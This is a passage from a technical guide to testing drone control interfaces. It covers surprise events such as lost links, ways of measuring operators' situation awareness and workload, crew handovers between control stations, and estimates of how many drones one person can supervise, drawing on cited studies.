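The ratings were less complete because observers could hand out questionnaires only when it was safe and the crew agreed. The 69 runs produced 40 workload ratings, and one crew gave none. Workload was about the same in both arrangements. People who handled both jobs rated their situation awareness as good, while those in split crews rated theirs as mediocre. But Dao and colleagues had only 32 ratings of situation awareness and grouped the crews afterwards, so the difference may come from the crews themselves. They left formal comparisons to future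 laboratory simulations. It is often best to return to the simulator to investigate a puzzling observation from the field.

A live test can also be unrealistic. The NASA crews flew in the mornings, when the weather and wind were favourable, and had extra people to watch the aircraft and talk to the test authorities. These precautions were sensible, but an operator who normally works alone on windy afternoons has neither the good weather nor the extra help.

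A good compromise is to fly a real drone and simulate the hazard. NASA added simulated aircraft to some of its live scenarios, so crews had more traffic to deal with without more aircraft in the sky. A tester can also imitate a lost link by cutting off the operator's display and commands while a safety pilot keeps a separate working link. The test team then has to command the drone to follow its lost-link route, because its radio is still connected.

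Military flight testers approach danger gradually, a practice called build-up. They fly the mildest version of a test first, compare the result with their prediction, and try a harsher version only if it matches. Anyone on the team can stop the run with an agreed radio call. For a drone interface, build-up could mean starting with a lost link at a safe height over empty ground, with no other tasks for the person flying, then adding distraction and tighter timing on later flights. Test staff should fly the build-up versions so that the representative operator has not rehearsed the scenario before flying the final version.

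The safety pilot can also distort the result. Operators who know that someone is ready to take over may wait for them to do so, and a nervous safety pilot may step in before the operator has had time to notice the problem. The team should set the takeover point beforehand, such as a minimum height or a boundary on the map, and leave enough room for the safety pilot to recover the drone from there. If the drone reaches that point because the operator misread the display, the run counts as a failure for the interface, even if the safety pilot lands the drone safely. The test plan should also cover the safety pilot's controller, since the one in Warwickshire contributed to the drone's crash.

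## Running a session and measuring what the operator understood

A session runs much the same way in a simulator as in the field. The operator gets a briefing, trains, flies a routine trip, deals with an unannounced event, and then reviews the recording with the testers. The hard part is finding out what operators believe without giving them information they wouldn't have at work.

### From the briefing to the debrief

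*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) is a good model. The researchers gave 20 pilots the same aerodynamic stall twice in a moving simulator, once with a warning and once without, in varying order.

The pilots first had a 20-minute briefing that covered the recovery procedure step by step. They then practised recovering from eight upsets and repeated the last one until they could do it properly, which took two or three attempts on average and five at most. This training ruled out never having learned the procedure as an explanation for later failures.

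The experimenters also led the pilots to believe that the second half of the session would be about illusions of motion, and a questionnaire beforehand had asked about their experience of such illusions. Before the unannounced stall, the experimenters asked them to climb when they reached an airfield and to notice how the climb felt. The stall began about five seconds early, just as the pilots were rating their sickness on a scale mounted beside the throttle levers, away from the flight displays.

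Pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when the stall surprised them, although all of them had just practised it. Earlier experiments that Landman and colleagues cite also found slower responses to unexpected events. A test with announced emergencies can therefore make an interface look better than it is. (The pilots were looking away only in the surprise version, so distraction probably affected some of the results, such as response times.)

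A drone session can follow the same pattern. The tester explains that the operator will survey a power line, should respond to anything that happens as they would at work, and may stop at any time. This briefing is true but doesn't mention that the drone will lose its link during the session.

Routine flying follows the training and the unaided trip, and it has to last until the operator has stopped waiting for something to go wrong. Many experiments skip this. In *FleetScape* (2026), pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings for seven minutes at a time. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), people guided 20 simulated robots towards a target in tasks that lasted five minutes. Those lengths suit a comparison of displays but are too short for attention to drift. For a drone whose trips last an hour, twenty or thirty minutes before the trigger is a reasonable start. A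 trial run will show whether that is enough, because operators who have settled in start to chat, look around and leave the map alone for minutes at a time.

After the trigger, the tester lets the flight run until the operator recovers, a time limit expires or the drone reaches the agreed takeover point. Stopping at the first clear mistake would prevent the team from learning how long the operator's false belief lasts and what corrects it.

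In the debrief, the tester replays the recording, stops it just before the event and asks what the operator thought the drone was doing. The tester has to ask this before explaining anything, because people who know the answer tend to remember having suspected it. The tester should also ask whether the operator had expected the event. Landman and colleagues asked their pilots this, and had them rate their surprise from 0 to 10. If most operators expected the lost link, the session has not tested surprise. At the end, the tester explains the cover story and asks the operator not to tell colleagues who have yet to take part.

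### How testers give the game away

A tester who likes the operator will want to help. Asking "Are you sure?", suddenly going quiet or audibly picking up a pen is enough to make the operator look at the screen again. To avoid giving such cues, the tester can sit in another room and answer questions from a script. If the operator asks whether the drone is meant to be turning, the scripted reply might be "What would you do if you were alone?"

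Questions also act as prompts, because an operator who hears "What mode is the drone in?" learns that the mode may have changed. Testers can reduce this effect by asking the same questions at every pause, including when nothing has happened. Operators who think aloud give testers a running account of what they believe, but doing so slows them down and may lead them to check things they would otherwise have ignored.

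Repeating the same events across runs can prepare operators for them, just as a warning would. In *FleetScape*, each pilot flew three runs after a practice session. The practice session and every run had three pauses for questions, and in each run the second and third pauses came during a GPS fault. By the last run, a pilot could reasonably expect both the faults and the questions. This matters more in a test of whether people notice a fault than in a comparison of fleet sizes, which was the purpose of the study.

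### What the recordings show

On the power-line flight, the link dropped at second 0, the drone turned for home at second 30, and the link returned at second 40. Suppose the operator drags a waypoint at seconds 48 and 61, looks at the "RTL" label at second 96 and cancels the return at second 100. If the team starts timing when the link returns and the screen can show the drone's true state, the operator takes 56 seconds to notice and 60 to act. If it starts timing at the turn for home, those times are 66 and 70 seconds. The team has to choose the starting point before the first session.

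A test plan needs to define what counts as noticing an alert. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* proposes measuring the time to acknowledge and the time to verify separately. This distinction is useful for any alert, because an operator can silence an alarm without working out what it means.

Averages of these times can mislead. In *A Usability Evaluation of the Communication Tool prototype prepared in Adobe XD*, Swaroop timed six members of a NASA drone-testing team as they looked for their own next task on a screen. The quickest took 27 seconds and the slowest took 420. The geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values, was 85 seconds. That is well inside the two-minute limit, even though two of the six exceeded it. Operators who never notice an event are a worse problem, because they have no time to average. It is safer to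 report how many operators noticed the event before a deadline that matters, such as the drone crossing a road.

Logs of the operator's inputs show wrong actions, missing actions and correct actions that came too late. The control station has to record inputs that had no effect, because a waypoint drag that the drone ignored may not appear in the drone's own logs. Actions are only indirect evidence of what the operator believed. An operator who presses "cancel" whenever anything looks odd will be right whenever cancelling is the correct response, even without understanding the problem. An operator who does nothing will look competent whenever the drone recovers without input.

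An eye tracker also records the order in which people looked at things and for how long. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, used one to compare two ways of working alongside a robot dog in a cluttered room. Half of the 30 participants had a map on a phone. The other half wore a headset that drew the robot's position and path over their view of the room and showed a small map in the corner. Headset users spent less time on the map but shifted that attention to the virtual graphics rather than the room, which questionnaires alone would probably not have shown.

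Eye tracking misses anything the operator hears, and a glance at "RTL" doesn't show that the operator knows what the letters stand for. Little research supports eye tracking as a measure of situation awareness, according to *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*.

### Asking the operator what is happening

A tester can check for mode confusion by hiding the screen and asking the operator what the drone will do next. This is better than the most direct check, which is to ask which mode the drone is in and compare the answer with the log at that moment, because an operator can read a mode label off the screen without understanding it.

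In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, the tester freezes the simulation, blanks the displays and asks the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The tester then checks the answers against the computer's record. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking clear questions with definite right or wrong answers, only about things that matter to the operator's awareness, and at random times rather than all at the end.

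*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* shows how to derive the questions. Its researchers listed the operator's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, then what the operator must know to make each decision. For the power-line drone, one goal is to finish the survey, and one decision is whether to cancel a return. To make that decision, the operator must be able to answer Wiener's three questions: what the drone is doing, why, and what it will do next.

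The 31 participants in that study could also answer "I don't know", which lets testers distinguish a gap in knowledge from a false belief. An operator who knows they have lost track will probably check the screen, but one who is confidently wrong won't. Answer choices also need care because participants can guess. Qu and colleagues asked whether the robot could collide with a participant who stood still, and someone guessing yes or no would be right half the time.

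A tester can also ask questions while the flight continues. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator accepts each question when ready and may look at the displays to answer it. The tester measures both the time taken and the accuracy of the answer. A slow answer may mean that the information was hard to find, or only that the operator was busy.

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared these methods across 243 studies. SAGAT detected the differences researchers expected between test conditions in 94% of cases in studies that used it as intended, and in about 86% across all SAGAT studies. Real-time questions detected them in 73% of cases and SPAM in 64%. SPAM interfered with the operator's work in 40% of the studies examined for interference, but Endsley found no such problem with SAGAT.

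Freeze questions are the better choice in a simulator, but they don't work on a live flight. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a reason for looking into brain recordings instead. On a live flight, someone playing a colleague can radio the operator and ask where the drone will land. The question sounds like ordinary work, but it still draws the operator's attention to the landing point.

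Critics dispute how well the answers predict performance. Endsley's review gave average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, point out that the review left out about half of the correlations because it averaged only those that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 reported correlations, the average was 0.29, so awareness scores account for only about 8% of the variation in performance. The objection seems right, since leaving out weak results is bound to raise the average. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, describes the association as moderate.

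The swarm study has a milder form of the same problem. People with higher SAGAT scores tended to keep their robots closer to the target, with a correlation of 0.61. But this figure comes from the participants' second attempt at the tasks, which the researchers chose partly because it had produced more significant correlations.

Operators' understanding is worth asking about even if it correlates only modestly with their performance. An operator can understand the drone perfectly and still press the wrong button, or misunderstand it and still succeed because the link came back in time. Another operator with the same false belief may fail.

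### Sixty predictions and one bad moment

In a hypothetical test, twelve operators each fly the power-line survey in a simulator. The tester freezes each flight five times, hides the screen and asks what the drone will do over the next minute if nobody touches the controls. The choices are to follow the route, circle, fly home or land on the spot, and an answer may list several of these in the order they will happen. Of the 60 answers, 45 are right.

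| Pause | Situation | Correct prediction | Right answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the route | Follow the route | 11 |
| 2 | Holding for a helicopter | Circle | 11 |
| 3 | Link down for 10 seconds | Follow the route, then fly home | 11 |
| 4 | Link back after 40 seconds | Fly home | 1 |
| 5 | On the route again after a cancelled return | Follow the route | 11 |

The average score is 75%, but 11 of the 15 errors occur at the fourth pause. Operators are right 8% of the time at that pause and 92% of the time at the other four. An interface with three errors at every pause would also score 75%, and it would need quite different work.

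The wrong answers help to locate the fault. Suppose all 11 people who answered wrongly chose "follow the route". They weren't guessing, because guesses would have been scattered. At the third pause, 11 of the 12 also knew that a long outage sends the drone home. They didn't know that it keeps flying home after the link returns. Twelve people can't give a precise error rate, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above 60%, which should be precise enough for any team to justify changing the screen.

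The questions may have affected the result. An operator who has just had to predict what will happen when the link is lost is better prepared for the link's return than one who wasn't asked, so the problem could be worse than the test showed. Some operators should therefore fly the same trip without pauses, so that the testers can see whether they start dragging waypoints.

*FleetScape* shows how an average score can hide larger changes in its parts. As the number of drones rose from five to 15, the six pilots' average score for awareness of the mission fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. Their score for knowing which buildings had drones at work rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while their score for knowing how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58. These figures are rough because there were only six pilots.

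### Coding one episode

Scores show where operators go wrong, and examining single episodes helps explain why. For each misunderstanding, the testers record what happened, what the operator believed, what was true, what the operator could have seen or heard, and what followed. Here is the power-line episode in that form.

| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The link returned after a 40-second outage | Radio log |
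| Belief | The drone was back on its route | Two waypoint drags; the operator's account during the replay |
| True state | Flying home until somebody cancelled | The drone's log |
| Cue available | A small "RTL" label; the warning icon had just vanished | Screen recording; the eye tracker, which recorded no glance at the label for 56 seconds |
| Consequence | 70 seconds of flight in the wrong direction, about a kilometre at 15 metres per second, and two commands with no effect | Both logs |

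The entry for the cue is usually the most useful one for explaining the mistake. The screen may have shown no cue, or the operator may have missed the cue or misread it. This operator missed the label. If another operator looks straight at "RTL" and still drags the waypoint, a bigger label is unlikely to help.

The operator's belief is the entry most likely to be wrong, because the testers have to infer it. The inference is better supported when what the operator did at the time matches what they said afterwards. Two people should code each episode separately, and if they can't agree on what the operator believed, the entry should read "unclear".

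### Workload, usability and trust ratings

Ratings are much quicker to collect. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually straight after a task. But a low score is ambiguous, because an operator who wrongly believes that the drone is back on its route can also report a low workload.

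Measuring workload can't replace measuring awareness either. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But 30% of the participants showed no link between the two, whether the researchers measured workload by ratings or by performance on a second task.

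The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, alternately favourable and unfavourable, that people rate from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts 1 from each rating of a favourable statement, subtracts each rating of an unfavourable one from 5, adds the results and multiplies the total by 2.5, which gives a score from 0 to 100. (Swaroop mistakenly writes "divide" for the last step.) Swaroop treats anything above 70 as acceptable. The scale measures how usable a system seemed overall, so one dangerous moment in an otherwise pleasant hour may barely affect the score.

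More trust isn't always better, so trust ratings need to be compared with how the drone actually behaves. An operator who trusts the drone as much after a surprise as before may be responding sensibly to a rare fault or failing to learn from it, and the rating doesn't distinguish the two. It is more useful to ask how sure the operator is of a specific behavior, such as the drone resuming its route when the link returns. If the drone won't resume its route, an operator who is 90% sure it will has a misunderstanding that a general trust score would miss.

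### A rating scale for drone displays

Test pilots have long used the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how an aircraft handles. The pilot follows a decision tree of a few yes-or-no questions to a small group of ratings, then picks one. Donmez, Cummings and colleagues adapted the scale to rate displays instead of handling in *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays*. The operator starts at the top of this table and stops at the first "no".

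| Question | If the answer is no | Ratings to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator complete the task safely? | Redesign is mandatory | 10: vital information is missing, hard to find or too slow to reach. 9: the controls are confusing, which includes mode confusion |
| Does the display help to complete the task? | Faults require improvement | 8: it directs attention poorly. 7: it gives poor support for switching between tasks. 6: it leaves the operator to piece information together. 5: actions take too many steps |
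| Does it help with changing the plan? (Skip if this doesn't apply) | Faults warrant improvement | 4: it gives too little help with decisions. 3: its help is inflexible |

An operator who answers yes to every question rates the display 1 if it has no faults or 2 if its faults are trivial. Within each group, problems with getting information rank worse than problems with acting on it, because good controls are little help to an operator working from false information.

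An earlier version, from 2006, ranked faults strictly by stage, with faults in getting information highest, then those in analysing it, then those in deciding. A fault late in the chain could therefore never rank as critical, even if it threatened the mission. The 2006 version also left out faults in acting and relied on specialist terms. The redesign put safety first and added faults in acting.

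Donmez and colleagues tested the new scale with 60 students, who spent 15 minutes supervising either one simulated drone or four ground robots and then rated the display. Experimenters counted incorrect inputs. None of the 16 students who made some or many incorrect inputs called the display acceptable, while nine of the other 44 did. Students who made few or no incorrect inputs had about six times the odds of giving a better rating, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from two to 20.

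No student chose item 7, which then read "change blindness", probably because it overlapped with the easier wording of item 8. The researchers replaced it with poor support for task switching. Even after the redesign, forty-three percent of the students found some of the language too technical.

The researchers also tried versions written for a particular mission. Nine of the 15 students who used the ground-robot version reported that they couldn't mark destinations accurately, a serious fault that nobody using the general version mentioned. Some found the specific wording too long, but it seems worth using if only a few operators are available.

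No student gave a 9 or a 10 either. Perhaps neither display deserved one, but operators can't be relied on to give a 9 for mode confusion, because people who have mistaken the mode usually don't know it. The operator on the power line might give the display a 2 if the session ended at second 90. Operators should therefore rate the display again after the replay, and the testers should keep both ratings, because a much worse second rating suggests a fault that operators can't detect for themselves.

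### Whether people like what serves them well

Studies generally find that ratings and performance are only loosely related. In *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) reanalysed the raw data of 73 studies and found a correlation of only 0.16 between how well people did, for instance in avoiding errors, and how satisfied they were. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) reports much stronger correlations, from 0.44 to 0.60, across 90 usability tests. Those figures compare measures of the same single task, which is a good reason to ask for a rating straight after each event and not only at the end of the day.

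In Swaroop's test, the communication tool got an average SUS score of almost 84. Two of the six participants ran out of time on one task, yet its average rating for ease was 4.25 out of 5. Another task averaged 4.00, although everyone completed it, typically in about 20 seconds. Some ratings may be missing, because six whole-number ratings can't average 4.25, while four can. If the missing ratings belonged to the two people who ran out of time, including them could remove the mismatch between ease ratings and performance.

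Qu and colleagues' comparison is more careful. The headset and the phone did not differ significantly in usability, workload or the time people took. But at the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, against seven of the 15 phone users. A team that relied on questionnaires and a stopwatch would have called it a draw. (The advantage didn't extend to understanding what the robot was doing or predicting its next move, and it showed up clearly in only one of the three questions about perceiving the robot.)

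Headset users also tended to feel more confident that they would notice unexpected changes around them, scoring 3.0 compared with 2.5 on a five-point scale, though the difference could be due to chance. They weren't measurably better at noticing the remote-control car, the low obstacle or the person who walked in. An operator who feels more confident might look around less.

Ratings are still well worth collecting. They take a few minutes, they work outdoors where a freeze is impossible, and operators often name the fault in their comments. Of the 57 students in Donmez and colleagues' test who identified problems with a display, 18 said they couldn't have done so without the scale.

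Ratings can also reveal strain before performance drops much. When the *FleetScape* pilots went from five drones to ten, their workload rating rose from 4.2 to 5.8 out of 10, but the number of points inspected per drone fell only from 39.6 to 38.2. It fell further, to 32.1, with 15 drones. The pilots' answers to the freeze questions had already worsened at ten drones, with awareness of the drones' status falling from 0.86 to 0.63. When ratings worsen but performance stays steady, the next session should make the task harder to see what starts to fail.

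## Testing handovers, crews and one operator with many drones

When a drone has a second crew member or a second control station, an operator can know exactly what the drone is doing and still be wrong about who is controlling it. One person supervising several drones runs a related risk, because attending to one drone takes time away from the others.

### How a role boundary fails

Suppose control stations A and B stand at opposite ends of a long power line, and either can control the drone. Each operator believes either that they have control or that the other station does, and the drone responds to either A or B. That makes eight combinations, and both operators are right in only two. If each thinks the other has control, nobody responds to an alert. If each thinks they have control, both send commands and one operator's commands have no effect. They can also agree and both be wrong, for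 example when a transfer has failed and neither screen shows it.

Automation can also change what a drone is doing without the crew realizing. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstruct the loss of a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance drone, at West Wales Airport on 13 June 2018. A crew in training was landing it in a gusting crosswind. The automatic landing system did not sense ground contact when the drone touched down, so it aborted the landing and began another attempt. The pilots missed an alert on one display that was easy to overlook. They were watching the drone's camera feed, which showed grass, and air traffic control had reported a touchdown, so they concluded that the drone had landed and run off the runway.

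The pilot commanded an abort, which did nothing because the drone was already aborting, and two seconds later cut the engine. The drone was 40 feet up, and it glided across a road into a tree. (Lynch and colleagues mostly put the pilot's abort four seconds after the automatic one, but in one place they give two.)

The automation had taken back control of the landing, but the crew kept acting as if they still had it. Their abort command did no harm because the drone was already aborting, but the engine cut conflicted with that. Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent alert with a sound, and perhaps switching off the camera feed during landing. The reconnaissance camera faced backwards at touchdown to protect its lens, which may be why the second pilot first reported the drift on the wrong side. But the second pilot had also used the feed to check that the runway was clear, so switching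 it off could cause a different accident. Crews should try both changes in a simulator. The tester can recreate the situation by having the automation act, with only the normal alert, a few seconds before the operator is likely to give the same command.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

That landing shows the difference between three things that people tend to lump together as "control". Authority to act means that the rules allow a person to give a command. Ability to act means that the command would work at that moment, and that the person has the time and information to use it. Responsibility means having to answer for the result. The Watchkeeper pilot had authority to abort, but the landing was no longer in progress, so the command could not work. The pilot also had authority to cut the engine, and the button worked, but the pilot lacked the information to use it well. Investigators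 named the engine cut as the cause of the accident and listed the display as a contributing factor.

Some designs give the operator a veto. Lynch and colleagues reproduce a six-level scale for crewless vessels from a European Defence Agency group. At the "delegated" level, the vessel reports what it intends to do, then does it unless the operator objects within a set time. The veto is useful only if the operator can notice and object in time. The operator on the imaginary power-line flight took 56 seconds to notice that the drone was flying home and another four to cancel. With a 30-second limit, that operator would have had the authority to object but would have noticed too late to use it. A team should therefore measure how long operators take to notice and object before it sets the time limit.

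During a pause, testers can ask each crew member separately about one command, such as "cancel return": who may give it, whether it would work if they gave it now, and who would have to explain the result. If the crew members disagree about who may give the command, the procedures need work, but if they are wrong about whether it would work, the problem is more likely to be the display.

### A handover test, step by step

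A handover is worth testing in stages because a crew can do most of it well and still fail at one point. In this simulator test, control of the power-line drone passes from station A to station B.

| Stage | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Beforehand, change one setting from its usual value, such as the height of the lost-link route | With the screen hidden, the receiver can say where the drone is, what it will do next and what it will do if the link drops, including the unusual height |
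| Matching controls | Leave one control at station B in a position that conflicts with station A | The receiver corrects it, or the station blocks the transfer |
| Acceptance | Call the receiver away just after the giver offers control | The giver keeps watching and flying the drone until the receiver accepts |
| Interruption | Make an urgent radio call to both operators halfway through the transfer | Asked straight afterwards, both name the station that the drone is obeying |
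| Lost link | On separate runs, cut the link before the offer, after the offer and just after the acceptance | The drone obeys one station at most, and both operators know which, or know that they don't know |

Besides position and battery level, the giver should tell the receiver about commands waiting to be sent, functions that somebody has turned off, and instructions from air traffic control. People leave out whatever has become normal to them, so testers should test the handover with a setting that changed an hour earlier and that the giver has stopped thinking about.

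A lock that blocks a transfer between stations with mismatched controls would probably have prevented the accident at Nogales. It could also keep a crew from transferring control away from a failing station. The test should therefore include a case where the first station is about to fail and the controls don't match, to see whether the operator taking over can find the mismatched control in time. If operators can't, the station should also show which control is wrong when it blocks the transfer.

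The operator receiving a drone must actively accept control. In crewed aircraft, one pilot offers control aloud, the other says they have it, and the first confirms. An interface that transfers control after a few seconds without an objection will sometimes give the drone to someone who didn't hear the offer, is on the phone or has left their seat.

Better radio procedure can't completely remove uncertainty about who has control in the lost-link stage. If B accepts and the link fails, A doesn't know whether B accepted. If B sends a confirmation, B doesn't know whether it arrived, and confirming the confirmation has the same problem. When any message can be lost, no fixed number of messages makes both stations certain. The practical solution is for the drone to keep the only record of which station it obeys, and for each screen to show that record and its age. Testers can then measure for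 how many seconds each operator's belief differs from the drone's record, which is a better result to report than "the handover succeeded".

### When the automation hands over

When automation hands a drone to a person, the display has to provide the information a colleague could give in a briefing. Grindley and colleagues counted the topics nine pilots mentioned when describing interventions that they or the system had started. The most common topic was what the display showed, followed by the state of the drone, the condition of the technology and the task of monitoring it. All the pilots had been flying as part of a crew, so the person taking over may also have to tell a camera operator or safety pilot about the handover.

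These were interviews about remembered events, and how often a topic came up depends partly on the questions. They can't be used to measure how long a takeover lasts or determine which display shortens it. Grindley and colleagues also found little earlier research on how drone pilots decide what to do when they step in. The stall experiment with airline pilots is a better model for a test, which could replace the two stalls with an announced and an unannounced takeover.

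### Does a shared display help a crew?

Two people who can see the same screen might be less likely to disagree about what is happening. *Improving Human Ground Control Performance in Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested this with 40 students, all amateur drone pilots, who worked in pairs to supervise five simulated drones. One person directed the drones on a map while the other watched their batteries. Half the pairs shared a wall-sized touchscreen and half had separate screens. Each pair flew two four-minute missions, and in one of them a battery suddenly dropped to 30%. After two minutes, a facilitator asked each person one question about what was happening, one about what it meant and one about what would happen next.

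On the uneventful mission, the groups did not differ significantly on any question or in how many drones they brought home. After the battery event, 18 of the 20 people with shared screens answered the prediction question correctly, compared with 10 of the 20 with separate screens. The pairs with shared screens also brought more drones home. Pairs with separate screens asked each other more questions, which seems to have kept them informed enough in routine flight but not after the battery event.

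The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten pairs in each group, and two people in a pair influence each other's answers. The cause of the benefit is also unclear. The paper describes the separate screens as showing everything in one place and as giving limited information in another, so the groups may have differed in what information they saw as well as in whether they shared it.

The paper also reviews earlier experiments by Cheryl Bolstad and Mica Endsley, in which two-person teams defended a base against approaching aircraft and shared displays did not always help. In one experiment, separate displays hurt performance only when teams used them first and had no training in their partner's job. In a later one, where teams had that training, display sharing made no difference at low workload. At high workload, teams with fully shared displays did worse than those with separate displays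 or a summary of the partner's screen. A partner's whole display may be too much to look at in a busy moment. A team choosing a layout should therefore test it in a quiet flight, after a surprise and under heavy workload, because the best layout may differ between them.

### Estimating how many drones one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise at a required level of performance. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that it varies so much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour that no universal limit makes sense. A team can still estimate it for its own system from two measurements. Neglect time, N, is how long the operator can leave a drone alone before it needs attention. Interaction time, I, is how long each intervention takes, including the time needed to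 remember what that drone was doing. While one drone flies unattended for N, the operator has time for N ÷ I interventions on others, so:

fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

If each power-line drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and each intervention takes a minute and a half, fan-out is 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7. If remembering the situation adds another 30 seconds, fan-out drops to 5.5, or five drones in practice.

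The estimate assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If they need it at random moments, the chance that at least one of the other n − 1 drones needs attention during an intervention is 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × I ÷ N). If something such as a storm or a failed radio mast affects them all at once, the last drone has to wait until the operator has dealt with all the others.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy, with perfect spacing | Chance of another call during an intervention | Longest wait if all call at once |
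|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 28% | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 71% | 49% | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 100% | 63% | 9 minutes |

Suppose that a drone in a storm can wait only three minutes before it runs short of battery or drifts into trouble. The operator reaches the first drone immediately, the second after a minute and a half and the third after three minutes, but is too late for the rest. The same formula gives this limit of three drones if the safe waiting time replaces the neglect time: 3 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 3. If a company relied on the ordinary estimate and bought seven drones per operator, the operator could not reach all of them in time during such a storm.

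Averages make the estimate too optimistic, so it is safer to use the slow interventions and short waiting times seen in testing. The tester should also trigger several alarms together and record which drone the operator deals with first. An operator who handles alarms in the order they appear on the screen may spend the available time on the least urgent one.

The number of drones can also change during a shift, as colleagues hand some over or take some back. Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones, workload tended to stay higher than for people who had been watching the smaller number all along. This effect disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell when the change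 was an increase. Spotting a missing dot differs from supervising a drone, so this is a hint at most. Testers could reasonably check whether the receiving operator copes better when drones arrive one or two at a time than when a whole fleet arrives at the change of shift.

### One commander and a hundred robots

A field study for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) went far beyond these numbers. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The study took place in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, during the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme on swarms. A commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small aircraft and ground vehicles to search buildings and find a target. The commander gave groups of vehicles orders such as to survey a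 building, and software could choose the vehicles, plan their routes and swap out those with low batteries.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds, with a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) were overloads. Peak workload crossed the threshold in eight of the shifts. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's summary, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that overload lasted only a few minutes at a time and that the commander still completed the missions.

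Three percent is an average over long shifts, and the busiest period was much worse. On 16 November, the team had to launch as many vehicles as possible for visitors and keep them moving. Those 35 minutes produced 70 overload estimates, about one in six. That period is a better guide to staffing than the average, because a real emergency would also bunch the work together.

The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. This made them very unrepresentative of ordinary operators, though Adams and colleagues explain that cost, safety and unfinished technology made it impractical to use outsiders. The results show that someone with this experience can do the job, but not how many ordinary trained operators could.

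Other people also supported the commander by watching for hazards in the field, changing batteries and running the software that passed on orders, and the experimenter relayed messages. On most of the main test days, 80 to 90 real vehicles were available, and simulated ones made up the rest of the 100. The simulated vehicles always carried out their orders, whereas real ones sometimes failed to, so replacing them with real ones would probably have given the commander more to do.

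The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a computer model of a different supervisory task. That average couldn't rise when the scene got crowded, so the workload algorithm could have missed moments of visual overload. This matters because one commander considered visual demand the largest part of the job.

### ASSURE's staffing models

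US rules for small drones generally prohibit one person from operating several at once. ASSURE, a university alliance that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration, studied what it would take to relax this restriction. Its review of about 100 papers found no field studies resembling the operations that companies have in mind, and most participants in the studies it reviewed had no drone certificate or aviation experience. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) then relied on computer models of a supervisor's workload. The project had planned tests with people but dropped them in 2021 in favour of more modelling, partly because no suitable systems were available.

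In one model, a supervisor in a control room watched up to 100 delivery drones. The number of drones and the number launched at once had the most reliable effects on workload, while the length of shifts and breaks had no significant effect. Workload stayed lower when the supervisor passed an unexpected event to a separate supervisor than when they dealt with it while watching everything else. ASSURE also proposes a watch supervisor, who would check for colleagues whose attention has drifted.

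The separate supervisor is a sensible idea, but the handover is an obvious weak point. The models didn't include the demands a handover places on the receiver, the separate supervisor's workload, or several events happening at once. Industry experts told ASSURE to expect about one unexpected event per drone per week, most of which the drone would handle itself. For a fleet of 5,000, that is about 714 events a day. If one in ten needs a person for ten minutes, they add up to about 12 hours of work. A single desk staffed around the clock could handle that on an ordinary day, but a regional storm could cause a day's worth of events in half an hour.

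ASSURE's other model covered drones setting controlled fires along a ridge. It often predicted that a supervisor would be overloaded with four drones, which ASSURE thinks is too pessimistic, judging by field experience. Adams co-wrote this study and also led the DARPA study, whose field data rarely showed overload with about 100 drones. The tasks differ, but not enough to explain that gap, so neither number can safely be applied to other systems. The modelling software behind ASSURE's predictions also supplied the missing visual workload values at Fort Campbell. ASSURE says that tests with trained people and real drones must confirm its results.

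### Fighter pilots directing drones

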